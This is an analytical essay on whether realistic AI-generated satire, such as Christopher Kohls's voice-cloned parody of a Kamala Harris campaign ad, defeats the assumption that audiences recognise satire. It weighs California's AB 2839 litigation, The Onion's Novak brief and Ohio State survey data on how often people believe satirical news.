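# Does realistic synthetic media undermine the assumption that audiences recognize satire?

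## What satire assumes about its audience

Satire criticizes people or institutions through humour, irony or exaggeration, and the satirist does not mean its surface claim literally. In 2012 The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, named North Korean leader Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive. The story mocked Kim, but people republished it as true, according to Fortune (2022).

The philosopher Dieter Declercq (2018) defines satire more tightly in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, as a genre that aims both to critique and to entertain, with neither purpose merely serving the other. His definition includes grim works such as Orwell's *1984* and excludes comedy that only mocks politicians' looks. He also thinks that a genre works through knowledge that artists and audiences share. His example is Jimi Hendrix's performance of the American national anthem at Woodstock,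 where the distorted guitar imitated bombs falling on Vietnam. A listener who knows nothing about rock music and does not take the performance as satire will most likely hear noise.

Parody is satire or comedy that works by imitating a recognizable person, work or format. The EU's Court of Justice defined it in a case about a political cartoon that a member of a Flemish nationalist party had put on a calendar, which copied the cover of the Belgian comic *Spike and Suzy*. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the definition, a parody evokes an existing work while being "noticeably different from it", and it expresses humour or mockery. Plenty of parody is not satire, such as when someone imitates a singer for fun without criticizing anybody.

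Synthetic media means images, audio or video generated or altered with AI. In March 2025 a person in a Pikachu costume ran past riot police in Turkey, and real footage of it went viral. AI-made remixes followed at once, some showing Pikachu waving a protest flag or standing between Batman and the Joker, as shirin anlen and Kat Cizek recount in *How AI Ate Satire*.

A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows someone saying or doing something they did not. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio clips impersonated a candidate discussing plans to rig the vote and raise the price of beer. KQED's *Elon Musk Just Shared a Parody Ad* (2024) describes both that case and a satirical ad from Louisiana in 2022, in which a political action committee put a mayoral candidate's face on an actor playing an underachieving high school student. Both are deepfakes, but only the Louisiana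 ad is satire, a term that depends on a clip's purpose rather than on what it shows or how it was made.

The EU AI Act uses "deep fake" more widely, for AI content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that a person would wrongly take for authentic. Zolynski (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* that this definition covers much more than people. Under this wording, a realistic AI image of a real town square on fire could count as a deep fake, even with nobody in it.

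### The assumption

Many laws and platform rules treat satire more leniently than other false statements. Much of the reasoning for this leniency rests on the assumption that enough of the audience recognizes that the claims aren't meant literally, so satire misleads few people and deserves protection.

The first half of that sentence is an empirical claim, which realistic synthetic media could undermine. The step from there to protecting satire is a value judgement. One person could think satire deserves protection even when it misleads many people, because criticizing the powerful matters more, while another could think a few misled voters are already too many. Evidence about audiences can show how many people satire misleads, but it will not settle that disagreement.

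The assumption that audiences recognize satire doesn't require everyone to get the joke. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), a court brief filed jointly by the satirical news site The Babylon Bee and other satirists, acknowledges that many people have mistaken Bee articles for news, and that Donald Trump once retweeted a Bee story about Twitter shutting down its whole network to slow the spread of bad news about Joe Biden. The assumption can survive cases like that if they are rare enough, but it doesn't specify how rare they must be or who belongs to the audience. Regular readers of the Bee know what they are reading, but a stranger who sees one headline in a feed may not.

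In 2022 The Onion filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in support of an Ohio man who had been prosecuted for spoofing the local police. According to Michigan Public (2022), the brief argued that good satire is realistic enough to trick readers at first, and that they then "laugh at their own gullibility". If that is right, a moment of belief is part of how the joke works, and what matters is whether the reader eventually recognizes it. This seems a fair description of somebody who reads to the end of an article, but it fits less well with somebody who watches eight seconds of a video and scrolls on.

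Whether the maker meant a video as a joke is a separate question from whether the audience recognized it as one. The human rights group WITNESS, in *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released*, announced a study of more than 70 deepfake cases and warned that people increasingly use satire as an excuse after a video has circulated and done harm. A maker may be lying about having meant a joke, but audiences can also miss a joke that was sincerely intended.

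### The Kamala Harris video

On 25 July 2024, Vice President Kamala Harris released her first official campaign ad. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber who posts as "Mr Reagan", published his own version. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) gives the video's title as "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" and his following as roughly 80,000 on X and 360,000 on YouTube.

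Kohls kept many of the original visuals and the "Harris for President" branding but replaced Harris's narration with an AI clone of her voice. The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer* reports that the new version dropped the images of Trump and his running mate, JD Vance. Kohls also mixed in authentic clips of Harris speaking. WKBW reported that he told Scripps News the job took around 12 hours but did not reveal which software he had used.

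Kohls's script gives "Harris" lines that no campaign would put in its own ad. She says she is the candidate because Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". She calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and admits that she does not know "the first thing about running the country". She describes Biden as a "deep state puppet" who taught her to "carefully hide your total incompetence".

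The label was easy to find at the source. Besides its title, the video carried a YouTube notice that the sound or visuals "were significantly edited or digitally generated", and Kohls wrote in his description, quoted by ABC10 (2024), that he "had to produce a parody" of such a professional ad.

Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video the same day without its label, captioning it "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji. Ali Swenson (2024) noted in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* that the disclosure was visible only to people who clicked through to Kohls's post, and that Musk's caption did not direct them there. Some users proposed a community note, X's system for adding context to a post, but no note appeared. By late Sunday, 28 July, Musk had made clear that the video was satire by pinning Kohls's post to his profile and adding a pun that parody is no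 crime.

Musk's original post received about 130 million views by X's count. That figure is not directly comparable to Kohls's 80,000 followers, because one person can view a post several times and people who don't follow an account can see its posts. Still, most people who came across the video on X very likely saw it without the word "parody" anywhere near it. ABC10 found commenters asking whether the video was real or AI-made, so they were unsure rather than fooled.

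California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on 28 July by posting a screenshot of a news headline about Musk's share. "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal," he wrote, and promised to sign a bill within weeks. Musk replied that parody is legal in America. Government Technology's *Newsom Signals Intent to Sign Anti-Deepfake Legislation* (2024) reported that Newsom's spokesperson would not say which bill Newsom meant.

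On 17 September Newsom signed three bills on election advertisements and communications (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) and declared on X that he had made the video illegal in the state. Kelly Rickert, a California lawyer who later joined the litigation, discovered Kohls's video through that post. Musk shared the video again, according to Fox Business' *Newsom signs election 'deepfake' ban*. Kohls sued the same day, and by early 2026 the dispute had reached a federal appeals court, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the case page of his lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

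### Four questions about one viewer

In the days after Musk's post, commentators disagreed about whether the video would fool people. They were partly talking past each other.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but that hearing the words in her voice made the video "that much more powerful." Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke. He expected them to believe it was real because it drew on themes already circulating about Harris. The newsletter writer at Indicator doubted that anyone, or at least anyone a warning label would affect, believed Harris had called Biden a deep state puppet. None of them offered measurements of what viewers thought. Farid's expertise is relevant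 to whether AI produced the audio, which he confirmed, but much less to how audiences interpret it.

Four separate questions are mixed up in this exchange.

| Term | Question about the viewer | In the Harris video |
|---|---|---|
| AI detection | Does the viewer judge that someone used AI to make or alter the image, voice or video? | Notices that the voice is a clone |
| Satire recognition | Does the viewer see that the maker means it as satire, whatever the technique? | Sees that somebody is mocking Harris |
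| Literal belief | Does the viewer believe the factual claim on the surface? | Thinks Harris really spoke these lines |
| Attitude change | Does the viewer think better or worse of the target afterwards? | Trusts Harris less than before |

Suppose one viewer of Musk's post thinks a comedian did the voice, much as Maya Rudolph plays Harris on *Saturday Night Live*. This viewer misses the AI but gets the joke, and believes nothing false about what Harris said. A second viewer spots the voice clone within seconds but sees no joke, only a dirty trick by Harris's opponents. This viewer has detected the AI without recognizing the satire, but also doesn't believe Harris said the words, and may even end up feeling sorry for her. A third viewer knows that Kohls faked the voice as satire, laughs, and comes away associating Harris slightly more with the word "incompetence". This last case is close to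 what worried Farid, and it isn't obvious that a parody label would prevent it.

A video can also be only partly AI-generated. Kohls's video combines genuine clips with fake narration, so a viewer who learns that it is AI-made might wrongly dismiss the real footage too.

It is easy to confuse recognizing synthetic media with recognizing satire. Someone who answers "no" to "Is this video real?" may have noticed a synthetic voice or recognized a joke. The California law that Newsom signed had a similar ambiguity. It applied to content that would look to a reasonable person like an "authentic record", in the wording set out in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), and a viewer can avoid that mistake by noticing either the AI or the joke.

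Satire assumes that its audience will recognize it as satire and not believe it literally. Noticing that something was made with AI matters to this assumption only insofar as it helps people see the joke or keeps them from believing the claim. Changing people's attitudes does not count against the assumption, because persuasion is much of what political satire is for. Kohls said he hoped his video would lessen Harris's chances of winning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris AI video creator sues California over Newsom deepfake law*. If some viewers did like her less afterwards, that alone would not show that he had deceived them. One can still object that a fake damages people who never said the words, but that is a different objection from saying that the audience did not get the joke.

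### Why realism could matter

Visible fakery used to be one sign that a scene was staged. Viewers of *Saturday Night Live* can see that Rudolph is a performer playing Harris. Early AI video also had visible flaws, and anlen and Cizek mention uncanny faces and rubbery physics. They contrast these with the output of Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI released in September 2025, which they think resembles live footage. They conclude that the shared sense of what is real, on which satire relies, is dissolving. They base this on how the clips look and do not test it on viewers. Written satire has always worked without visible fakery. The Onion deliberately copies the dry tone of news agency stories, and told the Supreme Court that parody "has to plausibly mimic the original". Audiences can also recognize satire by its absurd words or a familiar source. But a reposted clip can lose its title or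 a familiar account name, while a performer's face stays in it. Musk's post of the Harris video did not include Kohls's title, so people scrolling past had to judge it by the lines themselves and a laughing emoji.

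## Four positions on satire and realism

Much of the argument about realistic satire has happened in court filings over AB 2839, one of the bills Newsom signed in September 2024. It banned people from knowingly sharing certain fake audio, images and video in the 120 days before an election. The ban covered a fake of a candidate if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record and it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. The person sharing it also had to act with "malice", which here meant knowing the content was false or recklessly ignoring whether it was.

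Satirists could share such fakes legally if they added a disclaimer, a notice on or beside content saying that it is AI-made, altered or satirical. AB 2839 required the notice to say that the item "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Judge John A. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). By then its supporters and opponents had made most of the arguments for and against labelling satire. Writers on the question hold roughly four positions, and some hold more than one.

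### Realistic satire needs a disclaimer

The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that a reasonable viewer knows a *Saturday Night Live* sketch or an Onion news segment does not record real events, so the law did not cover either. It did not claim that audiences had stopped recognizing satire in general. Its other examples of videos that no sensible person would believe included a film clip with Trump's face on Superman's body and an edited video of Newsom taking the first step on the moon.

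The lawyers were concerned about satire that looks like a recording of something that could have happened. They argued that free AI tools can produce a highly realistic fake within seconds, and that viewers often can't tell whether the events in it are real. A label removes the doubt. It also protects the satirist from lawsuits, which is why the lawyers called it a "safe harbor". They didn't expect it to hurt satirists much, since a parody usually works only when viewers realize it is one.

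The Harris video is their best evidence because Musk's post left out Kohls's parody title, whereas a notice inside the picture would have reached everyone who saw the video on X. The point is strong because it doesn't depend on viewers being gullible.

The lawyers had much less evidence that viewers had been fooled. They cited an AI video from 2023 in which Biden seemed to announce World War III and the return of the draft, and noted that at least one viewer asked whether it was real. They also cited an online database of political deepfakes, which had close to 1,000 entries by March 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many people believed the fakes, and it doesn't separate satire from lies.

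The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a nonpartisan group that works on campaign finance and disclosure, supported California with an amicus brief (a brief from someone outside the case). It argued that even well-informed voters may struggle to tell real campaign messages from AI-made ones, and it compared the label to the notices that tell voters who paid for an ad. On this view, a disclaimer adds speech instead of suppressing it, and voters, who have free speech interests of their own, can then treat the ad with suitable skepticism. As a compromise, the group suggested that if the judge found the required lettering too burdensome, he could cap the notice at a set share of the ad. A court had set such a cap at 40 percent for a San Francisco rule on donor disclosures, though a notice that size would still take up much of the screen in a satirical video.

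The group's main examples were not jokes, though. One was a robocall in Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the January 2024 primary, which a political consultant paid $150 to have made. Another was an audio clip that made Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, seem to shrug off police killings. These examples show that fake voices can be cheap and damaging, but not that people mistake satire for fact.

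Hawaii's lawmakers had similar worries. In 2024 they passed Act 191, which made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media about candidates unless it carried a clearly visible disclaimer. The law was meant to protect voters from "disinformation and misinformation" (quoted in Calvert 2026, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). It covered satire, though satire was not its target, because a realistic joke and a realistic lie can look the same. A federal judge has since blocked the law.

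In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research center for privacy and civil liberties, asked the judge not to strike down all of AB 2839 because of a few of its applications. EPIC took no view on whether the law was constitutional when applied to the satirists who had sued, and it pointed out that the judge could cut the labelling rules and leave the bans standing. The brief therefore doesn't show that EPIC wants satire labelled.

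EPIC argued that counterspeech, which means answering false speech with true speech, works only when listeners can check who is right. American courts usually prefer this remedy. Anyone can check a claim to the Medal of Honor against a public list of recipients, but nobody could keep a list of everything a politician has ever said. EPIC also cited *Fooled Twice*, a 2021 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, as evidence that people are bad at spotting deepfake videos and overestimate their ability to do so. But that study is about detecting AI, and a viewer who doesn't notice that a voice is cloned can still recognize the satire.

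### Audiences get the joke, and a disclaimer ruins it

Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Rickert conceded in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* that "someone somewhere may have missed the joke". They thought this didn't matter because courts apply a reasonable-person standard, which is based on how a hypothetical sensible viewer would understand something, not how each real viewer did. They found it implausible that Kohls's video had tricked voters into believing something false about Harris. An average viewer, they wrote, grasps that a candidate who brags about serving under a deep state puppet is part of a joke.

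The satirists also read the law differently from California's lawyers. The state said that AB 2839 covered a video only if a reasonable person would believe that the candidate really spoke the words. The satirists feared that it also covered clips that seemed authentic in some respect, such as the sound of the voice. Under that reading, a satirist could be liable for a clip that a viewer recognized as satire but did not recognize as AI-generated. Even under the state's reading, a satirist cannot know in advance what a judge will think a reasonable person would believe, so a cautious satirist would label everything.

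The satirists objected partly to the size of the label. The lettering had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video and stay on screen throughout, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the whole frame. Lawmakers could fix this by allowing smaller type. The satirists' other objection is harder to meet, and they illustrated it with a fake ad by the Bee in which Newsom endorses Harris. Pictures of smiling citizens alternate with pictures of streets full of trash, while "Newsom" assures viewers that they are hearing his "100% real message", made "without the assistance of any AI whatsoever". The joke is that he insists too much that the ad is real, and a notice across the screen saying that someone has manipulated it would give the joke away in advance.

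They also called the notice compelled speech, and Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), the legal group representing the Bee and Rickert, repeated that argument in its reply brief. Rickert's behavior suggests that the rule had some effect on people who would not use the label. She wanted to repost Kohls's Harris videos but held back because of the law.

The best-known defense of unlabelled parody is The Onion's 2022 brief in *Novak v. City of Parma*, which predates AB 2839 and does not involve AI. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that imitated the page of the police department in his home town of Parma, Ohio. Police arrested him, he spent four days in jail, and a jury acquitted him. He sued and lost in a federal appeals court. The Onion's brief urged the Supreme Court to hear his appeal, but the court declined in 2023.

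The Onion's central claim is that good parody tricks readers at first. Readers take the page seriously because it looks and sounds like what it imitates. Then they reach a detail that cannot be true and reinterpret what came before as a joke, which they could not do if they had not first believed it. The Onion's brief does this to its own readers. It opens with a description of the organization in the sober style of a legal filing, then states that The Onion has a daily readership of 4.3 trillion.

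Imitation is also how a parodist criticizes the target. The parodist adopts the target's form, such as a police department's announcements or a news agency's prose, and exaggerates it until its logic becomes absurd. The Onion therefore objected to any suggestion that parodists are safe only if they warn the audience, and compared such a warning to popping a balloon in advance. It argued that a reasonable reader doesn't need one. It also thought that when officials and state media fell for a story, their mistake was part of the satire, since they had accepted an absurd version of their own views.

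The Onion concedes a point that other defenders of satire would rather play down, that some people take parody literally, at least for a moment, and treats this as a sign that the parody is well made. It follows that a more realistic imitation makes a better parody, and a cloned voice should improve on an impersonator. The argument holds as long as something in the piece reveals the joke, as the script of the Harris video does in almost every line. This is harder to do in a single image. Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who challenged Hawaii's law alongside the Bee, planned to share an AI image of Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green for reelection. People who know that Green is a Democrat will see the joke, but others will see a realistic picture of an endorsement, with no later line to correct the impression.

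Calvert, a First Amendment scholar writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the ruling that freed O'Brien to post it. He endorsed the judge's alternatives to punishing satirists: users can check facts together, the state can publish corrections, and schools or public campaigns can teach voters to spot deceptive content. These remedies would leave the satire unchanged, but they need to reach people in time, and the proposed community note on Musk's post never did.

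FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) fits here only partly, because it attacked AB 2655, a companion law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, and did not concentrate on labels for satire. The two free speech groups compared the fear of AI to earlier fears about new media, from the printing press to the telegraph, which critics in 1858 called "too fast for the truth". They said California had no evidence of an existing problem and had not given citizens a chance to judge for themselves. They also cited Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. This is mainly an argument about the burden of proof, and even if California failed to show that people were fooled, it doesn't follow that they weren't.

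### People misread satire long before AI

California's lawyers and the satirists agreed that sensible people recognize ordinary satire. In 2019, before AI could make convincing video from a sentence of text, R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, gave reasons to doubt this. They described their work in *Too many people think satirical news is real*, published by Ohio State News.

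Every two weeks for six months, the researchers collected the false political stories that Americans were sharing most and asked a representative group of more than 800 people whether the claims were true. They had not set out to study whether people misread satire, but satire kept turning up among the stories, often from The Babylon Bee, and members of both parties believed some of it. They also pointed to earlier research on *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit. That research found that conservatives regularly mistook the character's opinions for Colbert's own.

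The researchers were answering people like the columnist David French, who had criticized the fact-checking site Snopes for debunking a Bee story that he considered "obvious satire". French knew the Bee and the politics it was joking about, but some satirical headlines look quite ordinary to readers without that knowledge. The researchers cite an Onion story in which John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, described an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans". A reader would need a fairly good sense of how Bolton normally talked to notice anything wrong.

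They recommended labels and did not conclude that satire deserves less protection. They compared several ways of flagging false posts and found a satire label "uniquely effective". People believed and shared labelled stories less, and said they valued the warning. People also found the source less credible, which is a real drawback for a publisher, although publishers of satire may not mind if people distrust their sites as news.

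Their proposal differs from California's in two ways. First, the platform puts the label beside the story, so the comedian doesn't have to write it into the joke. Their examples were Facebook, which had tried such a label, and Google News, which had begun to mark some satirical content. Second, the proposal covers ordinary written articles, whereas AB 2839 applied only to digitally created or altered audio and visual media. If people were misreading plain headlines in 2019, a law about realistic video misses many of the mistakes.

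Defenders of satire can use the same evidence. Satire kept its legal protection during years when many people took it literally, so defenders can argue that some misreading has always been tolerated. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who treats each fooled viewer as a scandal. It is weaker against someone who thinks realistic video will multiply the number of fooled viewers, because people who tolerate some misreading have not agreed to tolerate much more.

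### A fake can do harm even when viewers recognize it

In all the arguments above, the problem is that viewers are deceived. Another view is that a realistic fake of a politician does damage even if nobody believes it, so whether audiences recognize satire is the wrong test.

California's lawyers came close to saying so. In the same filing where they defended the label, they called deepfakes "sticky", meaning that the fakes keep affecting viewers who know they are fake. They relied on a declaration by a witness, Alvarez, that summarized research on political deepfakes. From it they concluded that labelling or debunking could not undo the harm, and that the only effective remedy was to stop people from distributing the fakes.

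This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' defense of the satire label. If a fake sways even people who know it is fake, the Harris video would have swayed them with a notice on it, and the safe harbor would not prevent the harm. The lawyers did not distinguish between two kinds of viewer. Some people believe a fake at first and remain influenced after a correction. A label that is there from the start could protect them by keeping them from forming the belief. Others know immediately that a clip is fake, but it still affects how they see the target, so a label doesn't help them.

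Researchers report that fakes shift attitudes even when viewers know they are fake, but whether the law should respond is a separate judgement. California's lawyers judged that it should for unlabelled deepfakes, then drew back from that position for labelled satire. Farid also described an effect when he said that hearing the words in Harris's voice made the video more powerful. His remark leaves open whether satire should lose any protection.

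In the 1980s *Hustler* magazine printed a mock liqueur ad in which the preacher Jerry Falwell, founder of the conservative group Moral Majority, recalled losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. No reasonable reader could have taken it as fact. Falwell still sued for emotional distress, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1988. Calvert treats the case as the reason satire of public figures is protected by default. Someone who holds this position could answer that the ad did not use Falwell's voice, and that a clip in which he seemed to say the words would have injured him in a different way.

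EPIC's brief offers another ground, although EPIC did not use it this way. American law lets people sue someone who uses their name or likeness for his own benefit. In principle, the injury is the use of the person's identity, whether or not anyone is fooled. EPIC compared only deceptive portrayals to this wrong. Extending the idea to satire that everyone recognizes would also threaten cartoonists and impersonators, who use other people's faces and voices. Anyone who wants to stop cloned voices without stopping Maya Rudolph's impersonations has to explain what the clone adds. Its influence on people is not enough, since political satirists generally hope to influence people too.

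### Where they disagree

Most of the dispute comes down to five questions.

1. How common is literal belief? FIRE and TechFreedom saw no evidence of a problem, while the Ohio State researchers think people misread satire far more often than its defenders suppose. Their evidence comes from surveys, and a person can tell a survey that a claim is true without really believing it.

2. What causes it? If people are misled because a claim is plausible or because they don't know the source, a perfect voice clone may add little. If they mostly trust their eyes and ears, it could add a great deal.

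3. Does realism make it more common? California's case for singling out digital media needs the answer to be yes. If the answer is no, AI-made satire is in the same position as an Onion article, which some readers have always misread and which the law protects anyway.

4. Do disclaimers help, and what do they cost? A label could lower belief and also spoil the joke, in which case the Ohio State researchers and The Onion would both be right. Much may depend on how large the notice is, when it appears and whether the satirist or the platform adds it.

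5. Must real viewers recognize the satire, or only a reasonable one? Here California and the satirists chose the same test. Both cited a 2013 appeals court ruling about a satirical news item in *Esquire*, and they still disagreed about the Harris video. Proof that many real people were fooled would not settle a case under that test, though it might make a judge wonder how closely the reasonable viewer resembles the actual ones.

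## How often satirical news is believed

The most detailed figures on how many people take satire literally come from the Ohio State team behind the 2019 article on misread satire. That article summarized a survey for general readers, and Poulsen, Bond and Garrett later published the full analysis in PLOS ONE as *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*. On average, 7% of respondents said a claim taken from satire was "definitely true". The same survey could support a figure as low as 3% or as high as 44%, depending on what counts as belief.

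### What the Ohio State team asked

The polling company YouGov ran the six-month survey in twelve waves during 2019. The panel began with 1,204 people, and between 801 and 908 took part in each later wave. Before each wave, the researchers identified the ten false stories with the most likes, shares and comments on Facebook and wrote a short statement of each story's main claim. Of the resulting 120 statements, 48 (40%) were based on stories from satirical sites.

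Respondents rated each statement on a four-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The share who chose "definitely true" ranged from under 3% to about 16% across the 48 satirical claims. For the other 72 falsehoods, it ranged from under 3% to about 20% and averaged 9%. So people believed satirical claims slightly less often than ordinary falsehoods. In the researchers' regression, the difference in ratings was 0.07 points.

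These respondents never saw any satire, so the lack of a bigger difference doesn't show that people usually fail to see through it. They read a bare statement with no picture and no mention of the site, which the researchers had deliberately written without humour. For example, one satirical headline had Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez claiming not to speak English when confronted with the details of her Green New Deal. Respondents read that she had claimed this to avoid questions about the plan.

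That statement keeps most of the headline's absurdity, but others sounded ordinary. The Washington Examiner, which criticized the survey, quoted a statement that most Americans thought major media companies should apologize for their coverage of collusion between Trump and Russia. That sounds like an opinion poll result, and a Republican who called it true may just have been agreeing that the companies should apologize. Kyle Mann, the editor-in-chief of The Babylon Bee, complained on Twitter that paraphrasing the stories was "an awful way to figure out what percentage of people will believe satire", Relevant magazine reported.

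Poulsen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that they may have overestimated belief by making the claims more plausible. But they wanted to know what Americans believe about the claims in circulation, including people who heard a claim without seeing the original joke. Bedard and Schoenthaler (2018), in *Satire or Fake News*, describe how this can happen. People shared a satirical French article about Emmanuel Macron's contempt for shaking a poor man's hand nearly 600,000 times on Facebook. Someone then attached documentary images of Macron wiping his hands after touching an eel, and he had to answer for the story when he met workers at a factory. A worker who had seen only the eel pictures would count as a believer in a survey like Ohio State's without having misread any satire.

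The 7% is therefore the share of a panel who endorse the claim, whether or not they had seen the story, rather than the share of satire's readers who mistake it for news. The rate among readers could be lower, because they could have recognized the satire from the original headline and perhaps the name of the site. It could also be higher, because many people on the panel had probably never seen the story and had no particular reason to believe it.

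The sample also has limits. YouGov's panel was not a random sample of Americans. To compare the parties, the researchers kept only the 732 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They also dropped anyone with missing answers, including everyone who skipped the final wave, which left 480 people, nearly half of them 60 or older. Those 480 people gave about 51,000 ratings, enough to find patterns within the group, but it includes no independents and few young people.

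### How much of the 7% is sincere

Some of the 7% is probably expressive responding, which means telling a survey that a claim is true to support one's side, without believing it. For example, a Republican might say that a damning quote attributed to Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman, is real in order to express dislike of her.

The Ohio State team made a rough estimate of how common expressive responding is. In the weeks after the 2020 election, they ran a similar survey using false statements they had invented, which nobody could have seen online. Between about 2% and 5% of respondents called these "definitely true", with an average of 4%. The researchers treat this as the normal level of expressive responding, so they count a claim as sincerely believed only if more than 5% of people endorse it. Many of the satirical claims were well above that threshold.

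If 7% of people endorse the average satirical claim and, going by the benchmark, 4% would endorse almost anything, then about 3% may sincerely and confidently believe the claim. The same subtraction gives 5% for the other falsehoods. The study does not include these calculations.

This is only a rough estimate. The 4% comes from another survey, a year later and just after a bitter election, with different claims. Along with expressive answers, it probably includes some careless clicking, and it may include people who found an invented claim plausible, in which case subtracting all of it removes some real belief. Subtracting 4% could also be too little, because people may cheer harder for a story they have seen their own side share than for one they have never heard of. The same subtraction leaves 12% for the most widely believed satirical claim and a negative number for the least believed,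 so the 3% average combines a few stories that fooled many people with many that fooled almost nobody.

### The people who leaned towards true

The 7% also leaves out everyone who thought a claim was true but was less sure of it. Poulsen and colleagues don't give that share, but one can estimate it from their other figures. On a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), satirical claims had a mean rating of 2.35 and a standard deviation of 0.83. If 7% of the answers were 4s, then about 16% must have been 1s, 40% 2s and 37% 3s to produce that mean and standard deviation. That puts about 44% of the answers, the 3s and 4s, on the "true" side.

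The estimate could be off by several points, because the published figures are rounded and the 7% is survey-weighted and the mean may not be. Still, it gives a different impression from the headline number. The researchers conclude that most Americans understand that the claims in satirical news are false. If the estimate is about right, 56% understand this and 44% do not.

It would be wrong to say that satire fooled 44% of people, because the figure reflects how plausible the claims sounded on their own more than whether anyone got the joke. One statement said that an Alabama state senator had proposed requiring vasectomies for unmarried men. Most people outside Alabama could not name a state senator there, and the scale had no "don't know" option, so they had to guess. Many would have guessed differently if they had seen that the story came from a site called Alternatively Facts. A weak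 lean towards "true" still matters somewhat, since people can repeat a claim or vote on it without being certain.

### Who believed which claims

Democrats and Republicans believed different jokes. The full analysis gives the share in each party who called these three claims "definitely true".

| Claim in the satirical story | Site | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar said that being Jewish is inherently hostile | The Babylon Bee | 7% | 20% |
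| A 12-year-old abuse victim in Alabama said she was too busy to be a mother | The Onion | 9% | 6% |
| An Alabama senator proposed vasectomies for unmarried men | Alternatively Facts | 7% | 6% |

The 2019 article in Ohio State News reports that, for eight of the 23 claims from the Bee, at least 15% of Republicans were certain the claim was true. In one story that fooled Republicans, Bernie Sanders criticized the billionaire who paid off the student debt of Morehouse College's graduates. Democrats believed the nine claims from The Onion more often than Republicans did, but less often than Republicans believed the Bee's. Almost one in eight Democrats was sure that Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

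In the full analysis, Republicans on the panel believed falsehoods in general more than Democrats did, but the gap between the parties was about 0.22 points smaller on the four-point scale for satirical claims than for other falsehoods. This complicates the impression that article left, that satire mostly fools Republicans. Republicans rejected satirical claims more often than other false ones. The researchers think this is because both parties understand humour about equally well. The mix of stories may also have played a part, since the satirical claims were split almost evenly between those that helped Republicans and those that helped Democrats, while more than half of the other falsehoods helped Republicans. The regression controlled for whether a claim helped the respondent's own party, so the mix is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

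People are usually quick to believe things that make their own side look good, and the panel did so with ordinary falsehoods. With satire, however, respondents were better at rejecting claims that helped their party than neutral ones. Poulsen and colleagues suggest that people find jokes about their opponents funnier and so dismiss them more easily as jokes. But respondents saw humourless summaries, so this explanation only works if many of them had already seen the original or could still sense the joke. Another possible explanation is that satirists make up wilder things about the other party, which sound false to everybody. The Omar claim is an exception to both explanations, since it was useful to Republicans and a fifth of them were certain it was true.

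The researchers were most worried to find that the more likes, shares and comments a false story had received on Facebook, the more people believed its claim. This link was stronger for satire than for other falsehoods. The usual skepticism towards satirical claims had disappeared at around 50,000 interactions, well below the average of about 155,000 for stories in the study.

The survey can't show whether popularity or belief came first. Popularity may cause belief, since people tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times and may take many likes as a sign that it is reliable. Or people may be more likely to share satire that is already believable. If so, a satirical site that wants a large audience has a commercial incentive to write jokes that people can mistake for news.

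### Studies that showed people satire

Other researchers have shown people something closer to real satire and report error rates higher than 7%, but each study counts a different kind of error.

The cleanest test of headlines is by West and Horvitz (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"*. They built an online game, Unfun.me, in which players edited Onion headlines to make them sound serious. Players also used a slider to rate how likely it was that unedited headlines from The Onion and real news sites came from a serious outlet. The scoring rule rewarded honest ratings, so players would have lost points by answering to support their political side.

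Of the Onion headlines that at least two players rated, 8% were judged serious news by most of their raters, 27% had evenly split ratings, and 65% were recognized as satire by most of their raters. Most headlines probably had exactly two ratings, so adding the 8% to half of the 27% gives an estimated share of wrong guesses, about 21%. By the same method, players mistook real news for satire slightly more often, in about 26% of guesses. These errors look more like general uncertainty than gullibility about satire.

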